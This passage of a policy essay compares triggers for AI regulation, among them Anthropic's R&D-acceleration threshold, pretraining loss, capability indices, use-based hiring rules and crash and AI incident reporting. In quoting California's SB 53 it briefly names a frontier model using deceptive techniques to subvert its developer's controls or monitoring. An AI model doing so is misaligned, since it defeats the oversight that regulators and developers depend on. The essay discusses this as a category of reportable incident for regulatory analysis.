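The team's estimates ranged from below the threshold to above it. Most members concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main analysis of benchmark scores gave a multiple of 1.9, and different assumptions gave 1.1 to 2.9.

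People who knew the evidence well also disagreed about when Anthropic had crossed the line:

| Date in 2026 | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in its public risk report | AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of 2 |
| 5 November | METR, using the private version of that report | One indicator implied 1.97, so Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July |
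| 6 November | Ajeya Cotra of METR, in a personal capacity | Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic, in a filing for its share offering | The company had met it, judging by the models it expected to build |

The July judgement comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. The personal view comes from Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra had not worked on the investigation or seen the redacted evidence.

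Anthropic's two November statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. Zinner points out that relying on forecasts is useful because, by the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind it has already taken place. But a regulator would struggle to defend a legal duty based on the company's unpublished forecasts.

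In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose that a definition should sort cases in a way that reasonable experts would largely agree on. They were writing about which research a slowdown should restrict, but the criterion suits any trigger. Anthropic's research threshold doesn't meet it, and the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

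Readers can't settle the disagreement themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason given the worry that AI may already be advancing too quickly, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's business. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions on both grounds and acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa.

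METR took no payment from Anthropic, so it avoided the main problem of Gujarat's pollution auditors. But it depended on the company for access. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also recognised that criticising redactions might cause it to lose access to companies in future. A regulator with legal powers to demand documents, like the AI Office, would have less reason to fear losing access. It could also read the confidential evidence, though the public would still have to trust its conclusions.

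With enough access, outsiders can find faults that a company has missed. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. For its review, METR used non-public material and asked the company more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

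In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. If this becomes normal, a small agency could rely on the evaluators' findings, provided that no company could dismiss an evaluator for an unwelcome finding.

### The federal review of 2026

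The US government began reviewing frontier models in 2026 without publishing the threshold for review. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

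In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). So a developer can't look up which ability prompts a review, how officials test for it or what score is too high. "Top" models could be the largest, those with the best benchmark scores, or those that worry an official.

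The powers that the government chose suggest its reasons. Export controls exist mainly to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries, and people abroad can use a commercial model over the internet. Early access lets agencies look for dangerous abilities and prepare for them before attackers can use the model. A voluntary scheme can start at once, whereas Congress might take years to agree on a definition and still get it wrong. Some secrecy is also defensible, because developers can train for a published test and hostile states may learn from it which abilities American agencies fear most.

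It is less clear whether the government had enough people to judge the models. A person who works 1,500 hours a year has about 125 hours in a month, so a 3,000-hour evaluation would occupy 24 people for the whole 30-day window. If three companies submitted models in the same month, the government would need 72 people. With a smaller team, officials would have to rely on the developers' own results or test for only one or two dangers. Export-control officials are used to questions they can answer from a data sheet, such as whether a chip exceeds a listed speed, but no data sheet lists a model's dangerous abilities.

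Other developers can learn very little from the 19 days when Anthropic's models were unavailable. Officials may have tested the models and found them safe enough, Anthropic may have added safeguards, or the two sides may have reached some other agreement. A rival would need to know which of these happened to draw any lesson for its own release.

An unpublished trigger makes planning difficult even if officials apply it wisely. A developer can't tell customers when a product will arrive, and it can't add safeguards in advance if it doesn't know what officials are looking for. It will probably consult officials privately before each release, which favours companies with good contacts in Washington. Outsiders also can't check whether officials treat competitors alike. Anthropic received a legal order, while OpenAI received a request. There may have been a good reason for the difference, but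 the public can't judge it without knowing the test. People have to guess both the test and how officials will apply it, whereas under Kaplow's standards the test is known.

Even the vague bank-charter criteria that Diver defended were public. Applicants knew that officials would consider the bank's earning prospects and the community's needs, so they could prepare evidence on both.

The government could limit secrecy to the test questions, where it is useful, and publish the kinds of ability that prompt a review, the office that decides, the deadline for a decision and a way to appeal. A company would then know to submit a model that had become much better at finding software vulnerabilities, but not which software officials would use to test it.

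### Pretraining loss as a limit

A single number that developers already measure would avoid many of these problems. Pretraining loss, which Pachocki of OpenAI proposed in November 2026 as a basis for common limits, is one such number. It reflects the probability that a model gives to the text that actually comes next. For a text of n tokens:

L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI publishes the loss under the name "log-perplexity", measured on code it kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, 0.91 means GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of around 40%.

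Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that most other techniques use what it has learned. OpenAI's figures give this some support. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. Under the proposal, companies would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

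Loss has several advantages for a regulator. It reflects better methods and better data as well as more compute, so the limit would still cover a frontier model trained efficiently with fewer than 10^26 operations. It is available as soon as pretraining ends, before the developer has turned the model into a product. An inspector with the pretrained model and a fixed sample of text could repeat the measurement with little compute. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

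But, as Kaplan pointed out, loss leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, sets OpenAI's losses beside the scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

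A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o1 and o3, both more capable models. The problem extends beyond these models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4's loss after almost three years, because OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training.

Kaplan also argues that a developer can easily game the figure by changing how it organises training or formats the evaluation. Since better models have lower losses, a company under a limit would want its model to look worse than it is. If the test used computer code, for example, the company could leave some code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later, in a stage the measurement doesn't cover. A company that obeyed the limit honestly might still put more effort into reinforcement learning,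 which Kaplan considers potentially more dangerous. Lorica notes that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, and so make a bigger advance once they were allowed to continue.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Each one measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can currently compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves. Models also split text into tokens differently. A regulator could address some of this by calculating loss per character on a secret collection of text. It would have to keep replacing the collection with text that no developer had trained on, and would need access to every company's pretrained models. The measurement would still cost far less than a biology trial.

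Deciding where to set the limit is harder. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Hooker made the same complaint about compute. Models might also reach the limit quickly. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one, which is hardly enough time for an agency to consult on a rule.

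Mowshowitz still considers loss useful to publish, as does Cotra, who called it a natural metric for limits. Publication is a light requirement, so a crude measure is enough under Heim and Koessler's principle.

### Capability indices

Anthropic's capability index, the other number in the table, does register later training. It is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which follows the method that Ho and colleagues used to place models on a common scale. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the method is item response theory, which examiners also use to compare candidates who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability θ and each task or benchmark a difficulty b. In a simple version, the chance of success is

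p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a describes how sharply success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Models don't all have to take the same tests, so a regulator could estimate a score from whatever results were available.

A general score can miss a specific danger. A biological design model, for example, might do nothing that a mathematics or coding benchmark measures, so it would have no meaningful score. A developer that runs its own tests could also deliberately get a low score by giving its model little time to reason. Benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure, and METR noted that models were close to the top marks on many of Anthropic's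 benchmarks.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes a more fundamental objection, that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. A degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the scale, but one point on a capability index may be a small improvement in one part of the range and a large one in another. This is less of a problem for an ordinary threshold, because officials deciding whether a model scores above 145 need the index only to put models in the right order.

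A trigger based on the speed of progress, though, needs a scale with equal steps, because "twice as fast" has no clear meaning if the points differ in size. According to Brinsa, METR's benchmark estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 as the evaluators changed their assumption about how difficulty was distributed across tasks. A legislature that wants a trigger that a regulator can administer should therefore prefer a level of capability to a rate of improvement.

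Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is sensible for companies that want to pace themselves, but a regulator that measured evasion or acceleration would have to exercise most of the judgement that a single number was supposed to remove.

An index would be more useful for deciding which models to examine closely. An agency could start with developers that already qualify by revenue or research spending, score their models, and fully evaluate the highest scorers, along with any specialised biological models that worried its experts. The hypothetical agency with 18,000 staff hours a year could score 30 models at 40 hours each and still have time to evaluate five of them fully.

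## Use as the trigger: New York City's hiring law and the EU's high-risk list

A use trigger depends on what someone does with a model, while triggers based on compute, revenue or test scores depend on the model itself or the company behind it. A law with a use trigger can cover software when it ranks job applicants but not when it sorts old invoices.

One argument for this approach is that harm depends on context. A program that misreads one document in twenty is a nuisance when it files invoices, but it can keep someone from getting a job when it reads CVs. Euronews (2025) gives CV analysis, the evaluation of school exams and the assessment of loan applications as examples of "high-risk" uses under the EU's AI Act. Training compute is a poor guide to this sort of harm, since a simple statistical model built on a laptop can unfairly reject women or older applicants. Governor Newsom similarly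 objected that SB 1047 did not take into account whether a system was used for critical decisions.

The other argument is that regulators for these fields already exist. A banking supervisor knows how lenders make decisions, can demand their records, and can apply the same law whether a clerk or a computer turned down the loan. In autumn 2026, New York City's commissioner for consumer and worker protection, Sam Levine, outlined an AI strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

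Relying on existing regulators raises H, the available staff hours in the earlier inequality N × h ≤ H, without creating a new agency. But N, the number of cases, also rises, because a single city has many thousands of employers, while perhaps a few dozen companies train the largest models.

### The same software, in and out of the law

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city passed it in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool.

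The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 has complied with it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

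The law requires an audit when an employer uses the tool to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules recognise three such uses: relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion supported by people or other evidence. The table applies these rules to four hypothetical employers with identical software.

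| Employer | How it uses the software's score | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rejects everyone who scores below 60 | Yes, because nothing else counts |
| B | Score 40%, work test 30%, experience 30% | Yes, because the score has the most weight |
| C | One third each for score, work test and experience | No, because the score doesn't outweigh the others |
| D | Recruiters see the score but make up their own minds | No, unless the score overrules them |

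Employer B could become employer C by changing three numbers in a spreadsheet. This would be gaming the rule, because the software would be no fairer. The change might not even reduce the software's influence, because if most applicants have similar work test results and experience, the software's score will still determine the ranking even at a third of the weight.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that someone who applies to two employers that use the same software may have the protection of an audit at one and not at the other, depending on how each describes its internal process. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. It doesn't have to register or tell the city if it decides it isn't covered, and the law provides no formal way to challenge its decision.

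Some employers seem to read the rules loosely. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service, in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, that many use a loophole exempting any company that can claim some human involvement. But under the rules, a recruiter's involvement doesn't exempt a tool whose score has the most weight. An employer that thinks it does is unlikely to learn that it is wrong unless an official asks how it hires.

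To check the claim, an official would have to interview recruiters, look at the software's settings and compare past scores with past decisions. Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers from outside. If each check took the 40 hours assumed earlier for checking a form, checking that many employers would take 15,640 hours, or just over ten people's work for a year.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

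About five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and searched for evidence that these 391 employers had complied. They found 18 audit reports (about 5% of the sample) and 13 notices to applicants (about 3%).

An employer with no visible audit report may have broken the law, or the law may not apply to it. It may use no hiring software, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its software has too little influence to count. It may also know that the law applies but still be looking for an auditor, have hidden the report deep in its website, or have withheld a bad result. An employer with no visible notice may have sent one by email, which the law allows. Wright and colleagues introduced the term "null compliance" for cases like these, in which a missing report or notice does not show whether an employer broke the law.

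A little algebra shows how little the 18 audits reveal. Suppose the law covered U of the 391 employers, including all 18 that posted a report. The share of covered employers that posted one is then

18 / U

U could be anywhere from 18 to 391, so the share could be anywhere from 100% down to 4.6%. If the law covered 100 of the employers, the share was 18%. Surveys suggest that hiring software is common, so the share was probably low, but Wright and colleagues found no reliable figure for how many employers use it. Even a reliable figure wouldn't be enough to determine U, because whether the law covers an employer also depends on how much weight the employer gives the software.

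The published results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have decided not to publish. Employers have a financial reason not to publish bad results. The penalty is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost much more. According to Columbia News Service, two of the 25 companies on a public tracker later took their reports down.

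French firms with 50 employees reported false headcounts to the state, which researchers could check against payroll records. New York's employers don't report any number to the city, and no other agency records how much weight a recruiter gave to a score.

### The Comptroller checks the city's work

New York City relies mainly on complaints to find violations. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how well this worked between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025.

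*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the city received "very few" complaints in those two years. Rejected applicants rarely learn that software scored them, so they have little reason to complain. Those who do suspect it may not reach the right office. When auditors made test calls to 311, the city's information line, operators misrouted 75% of them. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one operator told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

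The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the companies had posted the results properly. Nobody has established that all 17 broke the law, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few close calls. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and an arrangement for technical help from the city's technology office, but it made little use of either.

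All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the review could check compliance but could not have found employers that had wrongly decided the law didn't apply to them. More careful reviews of such companies would improve the audits but would not change null compliance.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it depended on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence is a weak defence, because the department had looked only at companies that came forward. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. But it declined to take the two steps that would have improved coverage the most, which were researching why complaints were so rare and setting up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported.

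Sources disagree on whether the law itself prevented the department from doing more. Wright and colleagues wrote that it gave the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller's auditors concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed but rare. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, and it now has a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among its early priorities.

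A yearly declaration would make better use of those people. Every employer above a certain size could state whether it uses software to score applicants, name the product, and explain why if it thinks the law doesn't apply. Officials could then pick out employers that claim an exemption for a product that others have had audited. Employers could still lie, but officials would have a written record of the false statement.

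Illinois officials don't have to determine how much weight an employer gave to an AI tool's output. They have to show only that the employer used AI for the decision. Since January 2026, employers there have had to tell employees when they use AI for hiring, promotion or similar decisions, and using AI that has a discriminatory effect has been a civil rights violation. The law is over-inclusive, because the state's definition of AI is broad enough to cover minor features of ordinary office software. As of June 2026, Illinois had also postponed its detailed rules on notices. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so its officials, like New York's, will probably have to determine how much weight the output carried.

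### The EU's list and its exit

Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider instead of the employer that uses the system. If a company sells one CV-screening product to a thousand employers, officials therefore have one product to classify instead of a thousand hiring processes to inspect.

Annex III lists the high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. A separate rule covers AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight.

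Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm. The system must do one of four limited things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make. A program that converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify. But a listed system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them, is always high-risk. Most software that scores job applicants profiles them, so the provider can't exempt it by advising employers to give the score only a third of the weight.

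A provider that uses the exemption must also document its assessment, which national authorities can request, and register the system in an EU database. Officials looking for doubtful exemptions therefore have a list to start from, which New York's officials lack. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, kept this registration but shortened the form, which no longer requires a summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption. Competitors and campaigners, who might have done some of the checking for free, will see that a company has claimed an exemption without seeing its reasons.

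Registration doesn't help with a provider that decides its system isn't on the list in the first place, since it files nothing.

That decision can be difficult even for people with no reason to cheat. appliedAI's *AI Act* (March 2023) reported on an attempt to classify AI systems that companies use in departments such as personnel and production. The sample contained 106 systems, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024). The researchers judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not place the other 40%. If every unclear case turned out to be high-risk, the high-risk share would rise to 58%. The questions in the unclear cases were mostly about critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

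The study is a limited guide to today's law. It used three competing drafts of the Act, and its sample came from a library of examples, so it may not represent the whole market. Some of the uncertainty has presumably gone, but Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, still describe classification as complex and requiring legal, technical and specialist knowledge.

If the 40% still held, a national authority considering 1,000 systems would find 400 unclear. At 40 hours each, these would take 16,000 hours, or nearly eleven people's work for a year. Clear examples from the European Commission could greatly reduce that work, because one published answer can settle many similar cases. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) described the first draft in June as the most detailed indication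 so far of how regulators would probably apply the rules. The draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were open for comment until 23 July, ten days before the duties for the listed uses had been due to begin.

### Sixteen more months

By then the EU had decided to postpone those duties. In November 2025 the European Commission had warned that delays could jeopardise the start of the high-risk rules. Governments were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would certify products. Companies had no harmonised standards, guidance or compliance tools. Harmonised standards turn a general duty, such as adequate accuracy, into technical steps a company can follow.

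The Commission first wanted to tie the starting date to the availability of standards and other support, with a final deadline in case they never arrived. That would have matched the reason for the delay, but companies could not have known the date in advance. The Council and the Parliament preferred fixed dates. According to AI CERTs, they took their positions in March 2026 and the political agreement came on 7 May. The final regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

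| Kind of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation's preamble gives missing standards and unready authorities as the main reasons for the delay, without ranking them. According to the preamble, the two together threatened the rules' "effective entry into application" and would have raised costs too much to justify keeping the date. Some legislators may have wanted a delay anyway, since cost to business comes up repeatedly elsewhere in the preamble and the whole package was a simplification measure. But the unreadiness was real, and according to Forkast, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities in June 2026.

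Of the two reasons, the shortage of authorities is more closely connected to the use trigger. A list that runs from exams to border control needs supervisors in every field and every country. By contrast, one office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models, and the duties for those models started on time in August 2025. Standards tell a provider how to meet its obligations, and they would have been just as late if compute had determined which systems the rules covered.

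Existing regulators can enforce rules triggered by use, and their staff, legal powers and knowledge of their field save the cost of setting up an agency. The New York and EU cases both weaken this argument for use as the trigger, because the regulators still have to hire or train people who understand the technology. New York's department had enforced consumer law for years and still couldn't reliably review a bias audit.

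The EU has nevertheless moved further towards sector regulation. The Digital Omnibus takes AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and leaves it to the EU's machinery rules. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to those rules by August 2028. The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component, because the old one wasn't clear enough for providers to apply. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone.

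The new dates also act as a trigger. A system on the market before its starting date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its provider significantly changes the design, and so are later units of the same model. A company could therefore release a CV-screening tool in November 2027 and stay exempt by avoiding major improvements. Officials will have to decide what counts as a significant change to software that its developer updates every month. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

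### Uses that nobody declares

A list of uses works best when a product has an obvious purpose. A company that sells CV-screening software has to advertise what it does to find customers, so officials can identify it from the advertisements. But a manager can also paste 200 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for the best ten, without the developer, the applicants or any authority knowing.

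Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The manager's employer may therefore become responsible for documentation and testing that it lacks the knowledge and staff to do. The original developer has to help, for example by providing technical documents and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service, which a small employer is unlikely to have read, may be enough to release the developer from this duty.

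The developer could search its users' conversations for signs of hiring decisions, but that would intrude on everyone else's privacy. If the model's weights are public and the employer runs the model on its own computers, the developer has no access to those conversations.

The Digital Omnibus shows one way to reach undeclared uses. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and any system that lacks reasonable safeguards and for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", so a developer can't avoid it by describing its product as a general image editor.

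This second test is fairly easy to administer for image generators, because an official can examine a product's safeguards and recognise a failure at once. It would be much harder to apply to biological weapons, because showing that a model could foreseeably help someone make one would require the kind of trial or specialist judgement that Anthropic and its outside reviewers found so difficult. A use rule that depends on what a system could foreseeably do becomes a capability rule and requires the same expert staff.

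Rules that depend on declared purposes are even less help against deliberate attackers. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers won't register as a deployer of high-risk AI. The attack is already a crime, but the police can act only once they know about it. Often only the developer can act beforehand, by testing the model and adding safeguards, and it must do so before it knows who the users will be.

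Supporters of use rules can accept all this, because use rules and model rules deal with different risks. A hiring tool causes harm through ordinary, lawful use by an employer that could change its process. The tool may be far too small to meet any compute threshold, and the evidence of harm is in the employer's records of whom it rejected. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous because of what its worst users could do with it, and the evidence of that danger is in the developer's tests.

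The two rules cover different risks, so neither can replace the other. The AI Office could spend 3,000 hours evaluating a large model for biological and cyber risks and still not know whether an employer's use of it puts women at a disadvantage. New York's inspectors could audit every hiring tool in the city without learning anything about those biological and cyber risks. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored high-risk settings was therefore a weak reason to reject a law about catastrophic misuse, though it would have been a good reason to pass a second law about those settings.

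The division between regulating uses and regulating developers is less clear when both sets of rules cover the same model. If a developer's update makes a chatbot worse at judging CVs written by non-native speakers, thousands of employers may start to discriminate at once, and each will see only its own small share of the cases. A labour inspector could find the pattern in one firm but couldn't correct the model. The labour regulator therefore needs a way to pass such findings to whoever supervises the developer. This takes much less staff time than having both regulators test the model.

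## Incidents as the trigger: crash reports for automated driving and frontier AI incident reports

Under an incident trigger, a company's duties begin when something goes wrong. Nobody has to decide in advance which models or uses are dangerous, and officials don't have to count training compute, test a model or work out how much weight a recruiter gave to a score. The weakness is that the company usually learns of the event before anyone else and decides whether it qualifies. New York's employers could similarly decide whether the bias audit requirement applied to them, and hardly any of them published an audit.

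American road safety officials have used an incident trigger for automated driving since June 2021, long enough to show what it takes to run and what it misses.

### Crashes with the system switched on

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving in at least some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current rules, which took effect on 16 June 2025.

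The order defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company must report a crash if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash began. Without this 30-second window, a company would not have to report a crash if the system handed control back to the driver just before the impact.

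| Deadline | Automated driving systems | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Five days | Death, hospital treatment, a struck pedestrian or cyclist, an air bag deployment or a tow-away | The same, except tow-aways |
| 15th of the next month | Other crashes with expected damage above $1,000, or less if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | None |

A police officer or a tow-truck driver could confirm almost everything in this table. Nobody has to judge whether the software was at fault, which might take months.

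The clock starts when the company has "notice", which can come from a press report, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if the company hasn't verified the information. A company therefore can't delay its report by delaying its own investigation. Determining which companies are covered is even simpler, because the order binds only those the agency has named and served, currently 106.

NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) gives the kind of workload figures that are so hard to find for medical devices. The agency expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates. It estimates that staff can screen three-quarters of them in 15 minutes each and will need two hours on average for the rest:

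9,574 × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 2) ≈ 6,582 hours

That is the work of between four and five people at 1,500 hours a year each, and the agency estimates the cost at about $708,000. This pays only for deciding which crashes to investigate. The companies spend roughly two hours preparing each report.

NHTSA has also relaxed reporting requirements that it found added little. Until 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, so they needed staff on call at weekends and holidays. NHTSA concluded that five days would serve its investigations just as well, because it often took several days to follow up and most companies contacted it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash anyway. It also stopped asking several companies to report the same crash, because the duplicates added little and sometimes confused its staff.

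### What the crash reports miss

A company can report only the crashes it hears about. Robotaxi operators monitor their vehicles closely, but most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners. As NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains, some of these cars record little and can't send their data to the manufacturer. If the owner doesn't get in touch, or doesn't mention that the system was on, the manufacturer may never know that it had a crash to report.

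A manufacturer that collects more data will therefore tend to report more crashes and may look more dangerous than a rival that collects less. The reports don't correct for this or for how much people drive, because companies don't have to supply their mileage. If one company reports 200 crashes in 100 million miles and another reports 50 in 10 million, the second has two and a half times the crash rate but looks four times safer from the crash counts alone.

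The 2025 amendments also stopped requiring companies to file a monthly statement when they had nothing to report. This saved paperwork for over a hundred companies, but it made it harder to tell whether a company that files nothing had no reportable crashes or failed to report them. This ambiguity is a milder version of the null compliance in New York. An official who wants to punish a company for hiding a crash also no longer has its signed statement that it had none to report.

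The best-known penalty under the order was for an incomplete report. In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In September 2024, the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

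That is about 1% of the current maximum, which NHTSA gives as $139 million for a related series of violations. Still, the case shows why hiding a serious crash is risky. A woman was injured, emergency services responded and the car recorded video, so the omission was likely to come out whatever Cruise wrote.

### Three definitions of an AI incident

An AI incident may leave none of that evidence. A model can send a false message or enter someone's computer without either party noticing, and the only full record may be a transcript on the developer's own servers. People can easily agree on whether an air bag went off, but even with the transcript they can disagree about whether a model malfunctioned, followed a badly written instruction or did what a malicious user asked.

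California's SB 53 avoids some of this difficulty by covering only very serious events. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a "critical safety incident" is any of these:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
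- a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The fourth is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out, since otherwise developers would have to report their own successful tests.

A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be the police instead of the Office. Neither deadline applies to a threat outside the definition's four categories, even if it is imminent.

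New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. As Governor Hochul describes it, the period starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred, so a slow internal inquiry could postpone the deadline. NHTSA's definition of notice prevents that kind of delay.

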